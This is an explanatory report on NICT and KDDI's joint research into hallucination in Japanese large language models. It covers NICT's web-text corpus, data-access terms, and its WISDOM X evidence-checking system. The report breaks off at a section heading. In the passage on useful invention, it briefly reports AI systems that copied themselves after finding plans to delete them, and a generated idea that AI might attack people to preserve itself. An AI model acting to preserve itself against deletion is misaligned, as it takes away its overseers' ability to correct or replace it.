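# NICT and KDDI's joint research on large language models and hallucination

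## What NICT and KDDI agreed to do in 2024

In November 2024, Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) and KDDI, one of the country's largest telecom operators, announced joint research on large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. They wanted to reduce hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the facts or the model's source material. NICT would contribute data from more than 60 billion web pages, and KDDI's research company, KDDI Research, would contribute techniques for suppressing false output. Mobile World Live, a mobile industry news outlet, reported these terms from a KDDI statement. Its report is only a few sentences long, so understanding the agreement depends largely on knowing what the two organizations were already doing.

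### Language models and hallucination

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. By doing this repeatedly, it can write a paragraph or answer a question. Its pre-training data is the text it first learns language and facts from. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a model's size usually means how many it has.

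NICT finished a trial model in May 2023. It had 39.7 billion parameters, according to the Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the trial, *NICTにおける大規模言語モデルの試行構築について*. NICT filtered 350 gigabytes of text out of 40 billion Japanese web pages, then trained the model on it for about 27 days using 128 Nvidia A100 processors. The model could exchange short passages in Japanese, somewhat clumsily, and NICT did not claim that it was comparable with ChatGPT.

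NICT went on to build larger models. Torisawa (2025), in *NICTにおける国産LLM開発の取り組み*, a presentation to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, listed trial models with 13, 40, 179, 234 and 311 billion parameters. Torisawa had asked several of them to develop an odd idea from a book on innovation into a concrete plan. The idea was that gambling might stop elderly people from forgetting their medicine. The largest model produced nearly the same scheme that people in the United States had considered and added a virtual-pet game, while smaller models did worse. The test used only one question, and Torisawa judged the answers, but the largest model was trained on the least data, so its size may well have helped. Torisawa added that small models can now do well too if developers train them on the output of much larger ones.

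Language models predict text without checking whether it is true. In *大規模言語モデルにおけるハルシネーションとその対策*, a lecture from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, Tsuta (2024) gave the example of a model that answers "Charles Lindbergh" when asked who first landed on the Moon. The answer names a real pioneer of flight, so a reader who did not know about Neil Armstrong would have no reason to doubt it. Tsuta named medicine, law and news as fields where such errors do serious harm.

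People at NICT do not regard all hallucination as a defect, though. The 2023 summary described it as the flip side of creativity. Ohtake (2024), in *NICTにおける大規模言語モデルの研究開発*, a talk two months before the announcement with KDDI, argued that a model that never hallucinated would be useless for drafting a new long-term plan for NICT. Ohtake wanted to know which parts of a text the model had invented, and whether invention suited the text's purpose. This goal differs somewhat from the "suppression" in KDDI's statement. A system that marks doubtful passages and leaves them in place would satisfy Ohtake but might not be enough for a telecom company answering customer calls.

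### The two partners

NICT was formed in April 2004 by a merger of the Communications Research Laboratory and the Telecommunications Advancement Organization, according to Tokuda (2025) in *Message from the President*. The communications ministry oversees and funds it. Kidawara (2025), in *生成AI時代の情報通信技術*, calls it Japan's only public research institute that specializes in information and communications technology. Most of its work has little to do with language. It keeps Japan Standard Time, forecasts space weather, and researches optical networks, cybersecurity and quantum communication. Its Data-driven Intelligent System Research Center develops the language models. In September 2024 NICT also set up a unit to speed up AI research across the institute.

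Ohtake explained that NICT had at first limited its work on text-generating models to basic research because of risks such as false information and discriminatory bias. NICT changed that policy in response to ChatGPT and began full-scale development in March 2023.

The case for building Japanese models is partly cultural and partly commercial. Ohtake (2025) argues in *Research and development of large language models* that foreign developers train their models on data with only a small proportion of Japanese, and that wide use of those models puts Japan's cultural uniqueness at risk. In the 2024 talk, Ohtake conceded that NICT could not match the big American companies in computing power, and counted the quantity and quality of its Japanese text among Japan's few advantages.

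Tuning a free foreign model on Japanese text would cost a Japanese developer far less than building one from scratch. Ohtake argued that this would leave the core technology under foreign control, and pointed to a sudden halt in sales of VMware's software through equipment makers and to the worldwide failures of Windows computers. These examples are a reason to worry about suppliers, but they do not show that a model built from scratch in Japan would make fewer mistakes in Japanese than a well-tuned foreign one, which is the comparison that matters for a project about hallucination.

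KDDI's head office is in Tokyo. KDDI Research, a separate company within the group, is in Fujimino, just outside the capital. It lists optical and wireless networks, quantum technology, AI, security and extended reality among its fields, and it also runs a think tank.

NICT and KDDI had other ties by 2024. In October of that year NICT, which distributes public research money, chose KDDI and four other companies to develop optical networks that span several providers. KDDI Research joined that work too, according to NTT, KDDI, Fujitsu, NEC and Rakuten Mobile's *NTT、KDDI、富士通、NEC、楽天モバイルによる共同提案* (2024). NICT's *テストベッドDCCSを活用することでAI基盤モデルの学習に必要なデータの効率的な共有が可能に* describes how KDDI and the electronics company NEC used a NICT testbed to gain access to training data for AI. In the language-model project, by contrast, NICT and KDDI each contribute something they made themselves.

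### The terms

NICT's contribution is its store of web pages, which Mobile World Live put at more than 60 billion. That September, Ohtake had put the number at 66 billion, mostly in Japanese and collected over 15 years. Only a small part of the text on these pages is fit to train a model.

KDDI Research's contribution is less clear. Mobile World Live reported that KDDI Research had developed technology to control hallucinations, but didn't describe any method. KDDI added that it would research and develop suppression technology "to match the trends of Japanese general-purpose LLMs", which are models that handle many kinds of task. "Match the trends" is vague, but it probably means that the techniques should keep working as Japanese models change, which would make them more useful than a fix for one model.

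The partners also planned to handle multimodal data, such as map images with associated building information. A multimodal model works with pictures or other data as well as text. To answer a question about the building opposite a station, for example, it would have to find the right shape on the map and match it to the right entry in the building records. It could hallucinate by attaching a real name to the wrong building. Mobile World Live did not report what the partners wanted the maps for.

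Mobile World Live's report gave no budget, end date or numerical target, such as a percentage by which hallucination should fall. It mentioned no promise to release a model, and it did not name the model on which the partners would try their techniques. Without a target or a test, outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the project has worked.

The silence about releasing a model may be deliberate. In the September talk, Ohtake said it was important to keep domestic data and models from leaking abroad, and questioned whether open-source release was a good idea. Ohtake was not speaking about the KDDI project, but that was the thinking in the research center that builds NICT's models.

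Mobile World Live also called the joint research "the first phase" of a project by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and NICT to strengthen Japan's ability to develop LLMs. This could mean the first stage of a longer plan with KDDI, or the first of several partnerships with different companies. The evidence favours the second reading. The ministry describes a project with almost the same purpose, in which NICT prepares training data, mainly in Japanese, and supplies it to the country's LLM developers in general. The Cabinet Office's summary shows that NICT was already planning joint research with a broad range of domestic organisations in 2023.

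Other partners followed. *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*, by Oh, reports joint research with the AI company Preferred Networks, and SB Intuitions and NICT (2026) announced a project on the safety of language models that began in February 2026. KDDI's Japanese wording would settle what "phase" means. If the company wrote *dai-ichidan*, a common term in Japanese announcements for the first in a series, "phase" is just a loose translation.

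The ministry's project was allocated 11.9 billion yen in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024, after a share of a 10-billion-yen item the year before. That money is for the national programme, and the cost of the research with KDDI cannot be calculated from it.

### Why these two

NICT and KDDI had already built an AI system together, a spoken-dialogue system for elderly care called MICSUS. They developed it over about five years with the software company NEC Solution Innovators and the Japan Research Institute, a think tank and consultancy. The Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP), a Japanese government research programme, funded the work.

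MICSUS asks elderly people about their health and also chats with them, since many have too few people to talk to. In an example from Ohtake's talk, the system asks whether the person has been eating three meals a day, and the person replies that they are eating heartily and that the pickles are good. MICSUS has to recognize this as a yes, although the person never says the word. It then continues the conversation with a remark about the vitamins in pickles, the kind of small talk it draws from the web.

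Ohtake reported that MICSUS interpreted what people meant with 93% accuracy and cut the time needed for health checks by 70%. Its small talk got a smile about one time in four. These are the developers' own figures, and Ohtake did not say how many people took part in the trials or describe the checks used for comparison. Even so, a 70% saving is large enough to explain commercial interest. After the government programme ended, KDDI kept developing MICSUS with partners to bring it to market, and was still doing so in March 2025, when Torisawa spoke to the ministry.

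The older system, MICSUS, mostly avoided the problem of hallucination. It relied on a version of BERT, a type of language model that developers mainly use to interpret text and seldom to write it. NICT had trained this version in 2020 with 400 million parameters, about a hundredth of the size of its 2023 trial model. Torisawa grouped MICSUS with the systems that NICT had built without generative AI. Such a system can misunderstand an answer or pick up a false remark from a web page, but it does not make up new sentences about somebody's medicine. If the partners wanted a successor that could talk more freely, they would have to deal with hallucination first. Their working relationship is well documented, but this motive is a guess, because Mobile World Live's report does not connect the 2024 agreement to MICSUS.

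By 2024 KDDI also had its own language-model business. On 18 March it announced an alliance with ELYZA, a Japanese start-up that develops LLMs, at a press conference (Aflo, *KDDI and ELYZA announce capital and business tie-up*, 2024). Mobile World Live reported that professors at the University of Tokyo had launched ELYZA. KDDI would own 43% of the start-up and another group company, KDDI Digital Divergence, would own 10%, making ELYZA a consolidated subsidiary by 1 April. ELYZA would supply the model research, and KDDI would supply the computing infrastructure and the network.

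The week before, ELYZA had released a 70-billion-parameter model intended for commercial use, reportedly the largest in Japan. That could be true only of commercial models, because NICT had expected to finish training an experimental model with 179 billion parameters in July 2023.

ELYZA was also working on hallucination. *モデル組み合わせによる日本語大規模基盤モデル開発と半自動データ作成フレームの構築*, a project outline from Japan's economy and industry ministry (METI), describes ELYZA's plan for a general-purpose Japanese model. The company planned to curb hallucination by training on data specific to Japan and using feedback on the model's answers, and it committed to publishing some of the resulting models and know-how. The KDDI group therefore had two efforts against hallucination under way, one with NICT and one inside ELYZA. The ministry's outline is more definite about methods and releases than Mobile World Live's report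 on the NICT agreement, which mentioned ELYZA only as background and did not say whether its models would use NICT's data or KDDI Research's techniques.

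## The Japanese web data and the terms on which companies get it

Before its 60 billion stored web pages can be used to train a model, NICT has to extract the text, discard most of it and remove duplicates. It provides the rest to partner companies under an arrangement that the government began to work out in 2023.

### From web page to training text

Ohtake said in the September 2024 talk that NICT collects about 20 million web pages a day. At that rate it would have gathered about 110 billion in 15 years, but the store held 66 billion. Collection was probably slower in the early years, or NICT does not keep everything. Ohtake estimated that the store holds about five times as much Japanese as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training.

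Very little of this data is worth training on. NICT removed the page code, judged only about 2% of the remaining Japanese text to be proper prose, and estimated that there was five times as much advertising. Training on poor text makes a model worse, even when there is a huge amount of it.

To find the useful 2%, dozens of workers spent several months going through 15,000 pages, containing 2.75 million sentences, and labelling the text as needed or not needed. NICT then used these labels to train BERT, the type of model it had used in MICSUS, to sort passages from billions of pages. NICT also removed duplicates. Oh contrasts this method with the usual one, in which programmers write the filtering rules. A programmer can easily write a rule that detects a page of links, but would struggle to write one that distinguishes an article from a sales pitch.

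NICT had not decided how much else to remove. Ohtake pointed out that a model never trained on discriminatory language or personal information cannot recognize either. Even so, NICT planned to add checks for harmful content, personal information and "word salad" (meaningless strings of words).

The amount of text that NICT kept has grown enormously since 2023:

| When | Pages processed | Text kept | Average per page |
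|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 billion | 350 GB | about 9 bytes |
| By September 2024 | 38.1 billion | 22.9 TB | about 600 bytes |
| Fiscal 2025 | 70 billion | 44.3 TB | about 630 bytes |

A Japanese character usually takes three bytes, so the 350 GB of text NICT kept in 2023 comes to about three characters per page. NICT must have rejected nearly all the pages outright. A year later it obtained 65 times as much text from slightly fewer pages, so the growth came from a different way of selecting text. NICT had originally compiled the 350 GB to train its earlier BERT-type models, and according to its July 2023 release, the text contained little noise. The later method either accepted more text or was better at finding good passages on untidy pages.

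Six hundred bytes is about 200 characters, or a short paragraph. This roughly fits the 2% figure, because the pages the workers labelled had about 183 sentences each, and 2% of that is between three and four sentences.

Between 2024 and fiscal 2025, the amount of text nearly doubled because NICT processed nearly twice as many pages, as Oh's summary for fiscal 2025 shows. The yield per page hardly changed. The 70 billion pages NICT processed were more than its whole store held in September 2024. The store grows by about 7 billion pages a year, so NICT was probably processing almost everything it had. Any further growth in the text will have to come from new pages or another change in the filter.

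Developers often measure text in tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides it. Ohtake put the 22.9 TB at 3.8 trillion tokens using NICT's method of division and an estimated 8 trillion using OpenAI's. Token counts from different developers are therefore only roughly comparable.

### What NICT learned from its own models

NICT used parts of this text to build its trial models. Kidawara, a NICT executive, took the models' answers to the question about gambling and forgotten medicine as a sign that models with more parameters are generally cleverer, but added that small models trained on the output of large ones needed further evaluation.

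Oh concluded from building many such models that the quality of the text, the amount of it and the training settings all had large effects on performance, often in ways NICT had not expected. Oh gave no scores, so it is impossible to say how much quality mattered relative to quantity.

Because of this uncertainty, NICT ran trials before training its next large model. In early 2025 it trained two small models, with 8 billion and 16 billion parameters, on a 2.7 TB sample of the new data. The training took 45 to 50 days on 12 machines. NICT wanted to test the equipment, estimate the speed and find a suitable mix of text. It used the design of Llama, Meta's freely available model, but trained the models from scratch and planned to do the same with the large model, using only Japanese text.

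Better evidence that a small model can catch up with a larger one comes from Preferred Networks, which later became one of NICT's partners. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that performs about as well as the company's earlier model with 100 billion. The company achieved this partly by cutting down a larger network and partly by training on synthetic text (text written by other models), which it used because it was short of data. NICT had plenty of Japanese web pages, but it also included synthetic text from Preferred Networks in the 12 TB of training data for its 208-billion-parameter model. By then, NICT evidently did not think any amount of web text was enough on its own.

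### What more Japanese text can do for accuracy

A model cannot recall a fact that was never in its training text. Many facts about Japan, such as the history of a small town or the rules of a local benefit, are on the web only in Japanese, so a model trained on more Japanese text should need to guess less often. This argument is sensible, but NICT does not appear to have published a direct test of it, which would involve training two models that differ only in the amount of Japanese text used and counting their false answers.

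High-quality Japanese data may not be enough to prevent hallucination. NICT trained its 2023 model only on Japanese text chosen for its quality, but the model still made up the plot of a film about Motoori Norinaga, an eighteenth-century scholar of the Japanese classics, and a committee in the city of Matsusaka to promote the film. NICT looked for both and found neither. Motoori was a real person from Matsusaka, so the model had apparently learned some correct facts and combined them with false claims. It was an early model with no further training after the initial stage, and a newer one might do better.

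More recent results come from the National Institute of Informatics (NII), which develops a family of models called LLM-jp. For LLM-jp-4, released in 2026, NII assembled about 19.5 trillion tokens of text, of which only about 700 billion, or less than 4%, were Japanese. NII reported that two of the models still scored 7.54 and 7.82 on a Japanese version of MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, compared with 7.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A model trained mostly on English can therefore give good answers in Japanese. But MT-Bench measures how clear and helpful answers are, so a high score does not show that a model has learned many facts about Japan.

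A quiz is a better test of that. According to ABCI, a public computing service for AI research, a project in fiscal 2025 built BuzzerQA, a set of Japanese questions modelled on quizzes for people. The researchers found that it still challenged the latest models. The models' knowledge could therefore improve, perhaps with more text, though the result doesn't show whether a lack of text is the problem.

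NICT's filter can let false text through because the workers labelled text by whether it was useful for training, not by whether it was true. It could pass a well-written article about a miracle cure and reject a correct but badly laid-out bus timetable. Training on more text can give a model more information, but it will not make the model check an answer before giving it, which is presumably why NICT also wanted KDDI's techniques.

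### Who may use the text

NICT gathered its web pages for academic research, which limits what it can do with them. In 2023, the government proposed sharing the data through joint research first, so that a company would receive the text as NICT's research partner. The agreement with KDDI follows this pattern.

The government's access plan left two legal problems for later study: how a partner could sell services that use a model trained on the data, and how NICT could supply the data to organizations that were not doing research with it. The plan named the laws on personal information and copyright as the main difficulties.

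NICT was already careful about copyright when sharing far less text than the several terabytes a company would receive. In 2023 it was developing a tool that compares a model's output with the training text and marks similar passages. In a published picture of the tool, NICT showed only the main keywords of the matching text, because reproducing the text might have infringed copyright.

The government also wanted to control who got access, partly to keep criminals from using the data and partly to strengthen development in Japan. It gave examples of possible conditions but left the details open. Recipients might have to follow its AI guidelines, have a development base in Japan, offer commercial services there, and show that they were organized to take responsibility for those services. KDDI would have little trouble meeting these conditions. A foreign company with a laboratory in Tokyo might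 meet them too, depending on how strictly officials interpreted them.

In its fiscal 2024 budget request, the communications ministry sought 1 billion yen for the data and for work on false information. It aimed to reach 3.5 TB of text under a three-year plan. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2023 then provided 10 billion yen for the same two purposes, according to the ministry's budget document. In December 2023 the ministry proposed changing NICT's official goals to include the new work. It cited the AI Strategy Council, a government advisory panel, which had called computing power and data the most important things for the state to support. People at the council had also expressed hopes for NICT's language data.

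The 10 billion yen paid for both NICT's web text and technology to deal with false images, video and sound, which the ministry assigned to others. Even so, NICT reached 22.9 TB by September 2024, more than six times the original target.

In March 2025 Torisawa told the ministry that NICT was using the supplementary budget to provide companies and others with up to 22.9 TB of text, along with its trial models. Oh confirms that NICT did this within joint research. NICT was still using the same arrangement in February 2026, when it began a project with SB Intuitions that draws on NICT's language resources. The problem of supplying data outside joint research therefore seems unsolved, or at least NICT has not made much use of any solution.

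Commercial use has progressed further. Preferred Networks developed *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base* with NICT and now offers it for download. A business with annual revenue of up to 1 billion yen can use the model commercially after registering, while a larger one needs a separate licence from Preferred Networks. Outsiders can thus get a model from the joint research, but this does not give them NICT's text.

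### Whether to publish the data

NICT's case for Japanese models rests on national security as well as the fear of losing cultural uniqueness and depending on foreign suppliers. Ohtake worried that fees paid to foreign companies would turn the Japanese into "digital serfs". Torisawa asked whether, a few generations from now, anyone would be able to tell Japanese anime from Disney's. Kidawara saw language models as a security matter because they were likely to become a main weapon in campaigns to influence what people believe, and thought Japan would need its own even if they never made much money.

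The government's Digital Agency agrees, at least about the government's own use of AI. In *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, the agency says it is essential to use models developed in Japan that suit Japanese vocabulary and cultural values.

None of this settles whether the training text should stay private. In *LLM-jp*, Kurohashi (2025), who heads NII, also wants plenty of good Japanese text and mentions culture and economic security, but insists that the models must be completely open. Kurohashi thinks some research needs such models, including work on whether information is reliable and where it comes from.

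NII has acted on this view by publishing a model with 172 billion parameters and the text used to pre-train it. NEDO, the state agency for industrial research, justifies the release in its outline *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築* as a way to raise the level of knowledge across Japan's research community. In September 2026, NII announced three more models in *大規模言語モデル「LLM-jp-4.1」シリーズを公開* (2026), under a licence that allows commercial use, and released the data from their later stages of training.

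NICT's doubts are partly about misuse. Kidawara warned that somebody could turn an open model into a malicious one, and NICT had seen its own model write a convincing newspaper report of a volcanic eruption that never happened. However, Ohtake observed that a model does not need to be very accurate to produce fake news. If so, propagandists can use any of the free models that already exist, and keeping NICT's data private will do little to stop them.

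The commercial argument seems stronger. If good Japanese text is one of Japan's few advantages, publishing it would give the American companies the same advantage. NICT may not be free to publish it anyway, because sharing the text raises legal problems even inside Japan.

Keeping the text private limits research on hallucination. When a model gives a false answer, a researcher with access to its training data can check whether the model copied the mistake from a web page or made it up. Only NICT and its partners can try this with NICT's text, whereas anyone can try it with the text NII has published. But the partners have far more Japanese text to work with. NICT had 3.8 trillion tokens in 2024, about five times the Japanese text that NII collected for LLM-jp-4, allowing for some difference in how the two institutes count.

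## How the two partners try to reduce hallucination

Developers can reduce hallucination when they train a model, when it generates text, or afterwards by checking the text. NICT has explained much of its work on training data and checking. KDDI Research has disclosed too little for outsiders to tell which stages its techniques belong to.

### Training, writing and checking

Some hallucinations come from the training data, which may contain errors or lack recent and specialist knowledge. Others come from a later stage of training, when people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they like. Tsuta gave the example of a model that answers yes when asked whether the Earth is flat.

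Better training text can only partly solve this. *LLM-jp FactCheck* (Kiyomaru, Deguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from NII's 172-billion-parameter model with the model's training text. It found supporting passages for correct answers but not always for false ones, which suggests that the model made up some of its errors rather than copying them.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a developer can supply a model with relevant documents while it is writing, but the model may still depart from them. In another of Tsuta's examples, a passage says that the Shinano River rises in the mountains of Nagano, but a model asked to summarize it writes that the river rises in Niigata.

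A developer can also change the model's choice of words, for example by running a second model that tends to produce falsehoods and penalizing the words it favours. This works well, but it takes 1.9 times as long as running one model and needs 2.2 times the memory. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *ハルシネーションから学ぶ*, a paper from KDDI's rival NTT, reduced these figures to 1.2 and 1.4 by adjusting the internal workings of a single model. Their method was more accurate than the existing alternatives, except the two-model method. The delay would matter to a telecom company using such a system on customer calls.

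After a model generates text, a checker can compare it with outside sources. If the model names K2 as the highest peak in the Himalayas, a reference work will show that it is Everest. Tsuta considered this method accurate but slow. A faster method is to look for signs of uncertainty, such as different answers to the same question. Tsuta rated this as less accurate. A model that has thoroughly learned a mistake will repeat it every time, so this method would miss it. NICT chose to concentrate on outside sources.

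### What KDDI has disclosed

Neither KDDI nor KDDI Research appears to have published the suppression method mentioned in the 2024 announcement, or any test of it.

KDDI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which came five months later, answers an international questionnaire about how companies manage the risks of AI. It lists security, safety, transparency, misinformation and robustness as KDDI Research's subjects. Hallucination could come under several of these, but KDDI's answers about research give no method for suppressing it. They mention a way to detect machine-translated text by translating it into another language and back, and watermarks that identify where an image came from, but neither would reveal whether a statement is true. KDDI also explained that ELYZA removes offensive, discriminatory and sexual material from its training data, but this would not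 remove false statements that contain no such material.

KDDI Research has published other work on language models. KDDI's *Launch of 'AI Security Portal' Utilizing New Classification Technology by LLM* (2025) describes a system that labels AI security papers by subject. In *日本語セキュリティLLMにおける継続事前学習と事後学習*, Kojima (2026) trained one of NII's models further on cybersecurity texts. The March to September 2026 news on KDDI Research's home page was mostly about mobile networks, awards and the company's own periodicals, and none of it was about hallucination. This is weak evidence that the hallucination work has stalled, since a company may keep a commercially useful technique secret.

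The closest published method comes from a different company, ARISE analytics (2025), a joint venture that KDDI and the consultancy Accenture formed in 2017. *Proposal of a Hallucination Detection Method Using Counterargument and Reevaluation Prompts*, by two of its employees, Yamazato and Koyama (2025), presents a method meant to detect hallucination without preparing the outside information that RAG requires. It uses prompts that argue against the model's answer and ask the model to think again. This presumably assumes that a model will keep a sound answer and abandon an invented one. But a model that tends to agree with people might abandon a sound answer too, as Tsuta's flat-Earth example suggests. Nothing connects this method to KDDI Research or to the project with NICT.

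### How NICT checks a text

NICT's checking system relies on WISDOM X, a question-answering program that finds answers in stored web pages instead of writing its own. NICT opened it to the public as a trial in 2015 and released a version using deep learning in March 2021. It searches 16 billion pages, about a quarter of the pages NICT had stored in 2024.

WISDOM X answers questions with a list of short answers, while an ordinary search engine returns documents that the user has to read. A user can ask which gene gives people the ability to use language, get the answer FOXP2, and then ask how FOXP2 does it. The program also answers "why" questions and questions about what will result from something. To do this, it has to recognize causes and effects in a sentence as well as match words.

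WISDOM-LLM is NICT's software platform for combining WISDOM X with several language models. Developers arrange the programs in sequences that NICT calls "thinking patterns", which run at the same time and produce many results for a person to look through. Torisawa justified the approach with a Japanese proverb that three people together are as wise as Monju, the bodhisattva of wisdom.

To check a text, the platform turns a statement written by a language model into a "why" or "how" question. WISDOM X looks for passages that answer it, and the platform gives each passage an entailment score. One text entails another when the truth of the first makes the second true, so a score close to 1 should mean that the passage strongly supports the model's statement.

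Ohtake stressed that the system searches for reasons why the model's statement is true, as well as matching it with similar text on the web. This helps when one page explains something that other pages only repeat. But a "why" question assumes that the statement is true. Searching for why coffee prevents baldness, for example, is likely to find pages by people who believe it does.

### Why people drink coffee after meals

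In the September 2024 talk, Ohtake showed what happened when NICT asked several of its models to explain why people drink coffee after meals. The largest, with 179 billion parameters, answered that caffeine promotes the breakdown of fat. Smaller models mentioned digestion, and one added that coffee prevents skin ageing. Ohtake displayed seven results from the check, including these five:

| What the model claimed | What the web passage stated | Entailment score |
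|---|---|---|
| Caffeine promotes fat breakdown | Caffeine activates lipase, an enzyme that helps break down fat | 0.996 |
| Chlorogenic acid in coffee prevents skin ageing | Chlorogenic acid in coffee is a polyphenol | 0.993 |
| More gastric juice improves digestion and relieves a heavy stomach | Caffeine stimulates gastric juice | 0.992 |
| Chlorogenic acid promotes fat burning | Chlorogenic acid helps to burn fat | 0.991 |
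| Lipase breaks down fat and releases it into the blood | Lipase breaks down fat and releases it into the blood | 0.990 |

The first passage clearly supports the model's claim, but it comes from a blog post about dieting with coffee, apparently by a manual-therapy clinic. The claim may be correct, but the post is poor evidence for it. NICT also trained its models on pages from the same store that WISDOM X searches. A model could learn a popular belief about coffee from diet blogs, repeat it, and then get a high score because WISDOM X had found another diet blog. Agreement between the model and WISDOM X is better evidence when they draw on different sources.

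The second result is worse. Its passage states that chlorogenic acid is a polyphenol, which doesn't support a claim about skin, yet it scored higher than the passage that does support a claim about burning fat. The third result has a similar fault, since its passage explains what produces gastric juice but the claim is about what gastric juice does.

A likely explanation is that the platform compared each passage with the whole answer, so one harmless sentence could produce a high score that then appeared beside a much more doubtful claim. The model that mentioned skin ageing had also written, elsewhere in its answer, that coffee contains a polyphenol called chlorogenic acid, and the passage supports that sentence almost perfectly. The model that mentioned a heavy stomach had also written that caffeine stimulates gastric juice. This explanation is a guess, because Ohtake did not say how the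 platform calculated the scores.

The seven scores ranged only from 0.988 to 0.996. They were in descending order, so Ohtake probably showed the best results from a longer list, and weaker passages may have scored far lower. Even so, a user would have had to read the top results to tell good evidence from bad.

No passage in the results addressed the original question either. Caffeine might help break down fat, even if that isn't why anyone drinks coffee after dinner.

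A single score may be the wrong kind of result for such cases. A label meaning "related, but does not support the claim" would have suited the polyphenol sentence much better than 0.993. In *LLMの生成テキストの真偽検証のための日本語真偽判定データセットの構築*, Masano, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese dataset for testing fact-checking systems. They added labels beyond true and false because those two could not describe every relation between a claim and its evidence. They also found that language models judged evidence better when the instructions set out the reasoning steps.

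Ohtake gave no error rate for the checking system. To measure one, NICT would need to test the system on statements that people had already judged true or false, and count the false ones it accepted and the true ones it rejected. A few results about coffee are not enough to establish an error rate, although NICT deserves some credit for showing unfavorable results.

### Rating the sources

Ohtake recognized that agreement with a web page was not enough, and wanted the system eventually to rate the page's reliability. The plan was to link the system with "OP technology", which probably means Originator Profile, a Japanese system for confirming who published something online.

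Knowing the publisher would help with the diet blog, but it would not always give the right answer. In another demonstration, NICT's system checked a text about Motoori Norinaga, the scholar about whom its 2023 model had invented a film. WISDOM X correctly found that Motoori came from a wealthy merchant family in Matsusaka and devoted himself to studying the *Kojiki*, an ancient chronicle. The source was the blog of an inn in Toba, which a publisher-based rating would probably have placed far below a university or a newspaper.

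NICT wants several AI systems to argue with one another and people to decide, rather than have the system delete whatever fails a check. Ohtake argued that no system could identify fake news with complete accuracy, and that automatic deletion could easily become censorship. NICT had built a prototype that responded to a false claim that Japan's health ministry was using Covid vaccines to reduce the population. Ohtake admitted that NICT's models were not yet good enough at this, but hoped that more data and training would make their counterarguments accurate.

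### When invention is useful

Another reason NICT doesn't delete everything doubtful is that some of it may contain a good idea. In June 2023 its researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, how a dialogue system could improve elderly people's lives. The team behind MICSUS, the elderly-care system, had already considered every suggestion it made.

NICT then gave the same problem to a scenario generator running on WISDOM-LLM. The generator produced ideas for one dialogue system to warn elderly people about investment fraud, another to deliver meals to their homes, and a third to organize a barbecue with the neighbours. According to Torisawa, the MICSUS team had not thought of any of these. A dialogue system cannot carry meals, and Ohtake conceded that the generator also produced poor scenarios, but a person could still turn some of these ideas into something practical.

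The generator also produced the suggestion that AI might cause society to collapse because it would develop human-like emotions. Ohtake had assumed that AI for elderly care would need emotions, and did not understand the idea at first. The reasons NICT got from language models were that such an AI might become jealous, lose control of its feelings or attack people to preserve itself. In March 2025 Torisawa connected this with a newspaper report of AI systems that had copied themselves after finding plans to delete them. The report supports only part of the suggestion, because self-copying does not show that an AI has emotions.

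This kind of invention is hard to combine with a system that searches for supporting evidence. A new idea often has no support on the web because it is new, so a strict check would reject it along with the made-up film. Ohtake's test is whether an invention suits the text's purpose. By that test, someone planning a new product could welcome the barbecue, but an official answering a question in parliament would have to avoid inventing anything.

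### Checking against government documents

NICT has also planned a stricter version of its checking system for official texts. The communications ministry's *AI安全性強化に向けたLLM生成テキストの検証・分析・改善等支援技術の研究開発* (2025) describes the project, which is part of BRIDGE, a Cabinet Office programme for putting government research to practical use. The Cabinet Office funds NICT's work through the ministry. The plan assigns all the development to NICT, not KDDI.

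The ministry judged RAG insufficient because a model can find the right documents and still introduce errors while writing. The new system would check the finished text, so it could work with any company's model. It would search national and local government documents as well as general web pages.

First, the system would divide the text into fragments, each roughly a clause with a subject, a verb and an object. It would write an average of at least 16 questions about each fragment to find passages that support, contradict or explain it, or that suggest an objection. An improved version of WISDOM X would search for the answers. Finally, the system would add comments for the user on what was wrong with the text and how to improve it.

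Checking clause by clause should make it harder for a harmless sentence to make a doubtful one seem supported, as may have happened with the polyphenol. Searching for contradictions matters even more, because a checker that finds support more easily than contradiction will tend to approve whatever it checks. The ministry acknowledged that the existing technology had difficulty finding contradictions, and planned to create examples to train it to do so.

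The ministry set two targets for accuracy:

- For at least 90% of questions, on average, one of the top three answers should be suitable.
- The system should write a valid comment on 80% of the fragments.

The first target excludes questions the system finds no answer to, because the ministry would treat a missing answer as a sign that the fragment is unreliable. This inference is reasonable for a claim about a national law, which official documents ought to mention, but less fair to a true statement about something obscure, such as a village festival.

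A person would still have plenty to do if the system met the second target. If it reached exactly 80% and its failures were independent, it would have only about a one in nine chance of giving valid comments on every clause in a ten-clause paragraph. That paragraph would also require at least 160 questions, so the slowness that Tsuta associated with outside sources could become a problem.

The ministry set these targets in January 2025, before the work was due to finish in March 2026, so they do not show how well the system performs. Neither target measures how many false statements the system would catch, so meeting both would not show how much NICT had reduced hallucination.

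### Letting the model write only the questions

In March 2025, Torisawa showed the communications ministry a safer design, which helps officials draft answers to questions in parliament and similar bodies. The language model writes search questions but no part of the answer, because of the risk of hallucination. The system uses these questions to find useful wording in government documents and gives the official the excerpts.

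NICT tried the tool on a real question about the ministry's guide to multilingual speech translation for local authorities. The questioner asked why the ministry had written the guide, what benefits it expected and whether local authorities could get financial help. Torisawa highlighted the wording in the government's actual answer that also appeared in the tool's results. The test involved only one answer, and Torisawa did not report an error rate or the percentage of wording found.

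The model cannot put a false sentence into an excerpt. It can still generate the wrong question and miss an important document, or find a government passage that is now out of date. An official would have to check for both, though a quotation with a known source is easier to check than a fluent paragraph without one.

NICT planned to extend the tool by using a model to generate criticisms of a draft answer and possible replies. In Torisawa's example, the model generated the criticism that the ministry developed translation technology for private companies but did not use it itself. NICT had to add a note that the ministry does use it.

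## What has been published since, and how other Japanese partnerships compare

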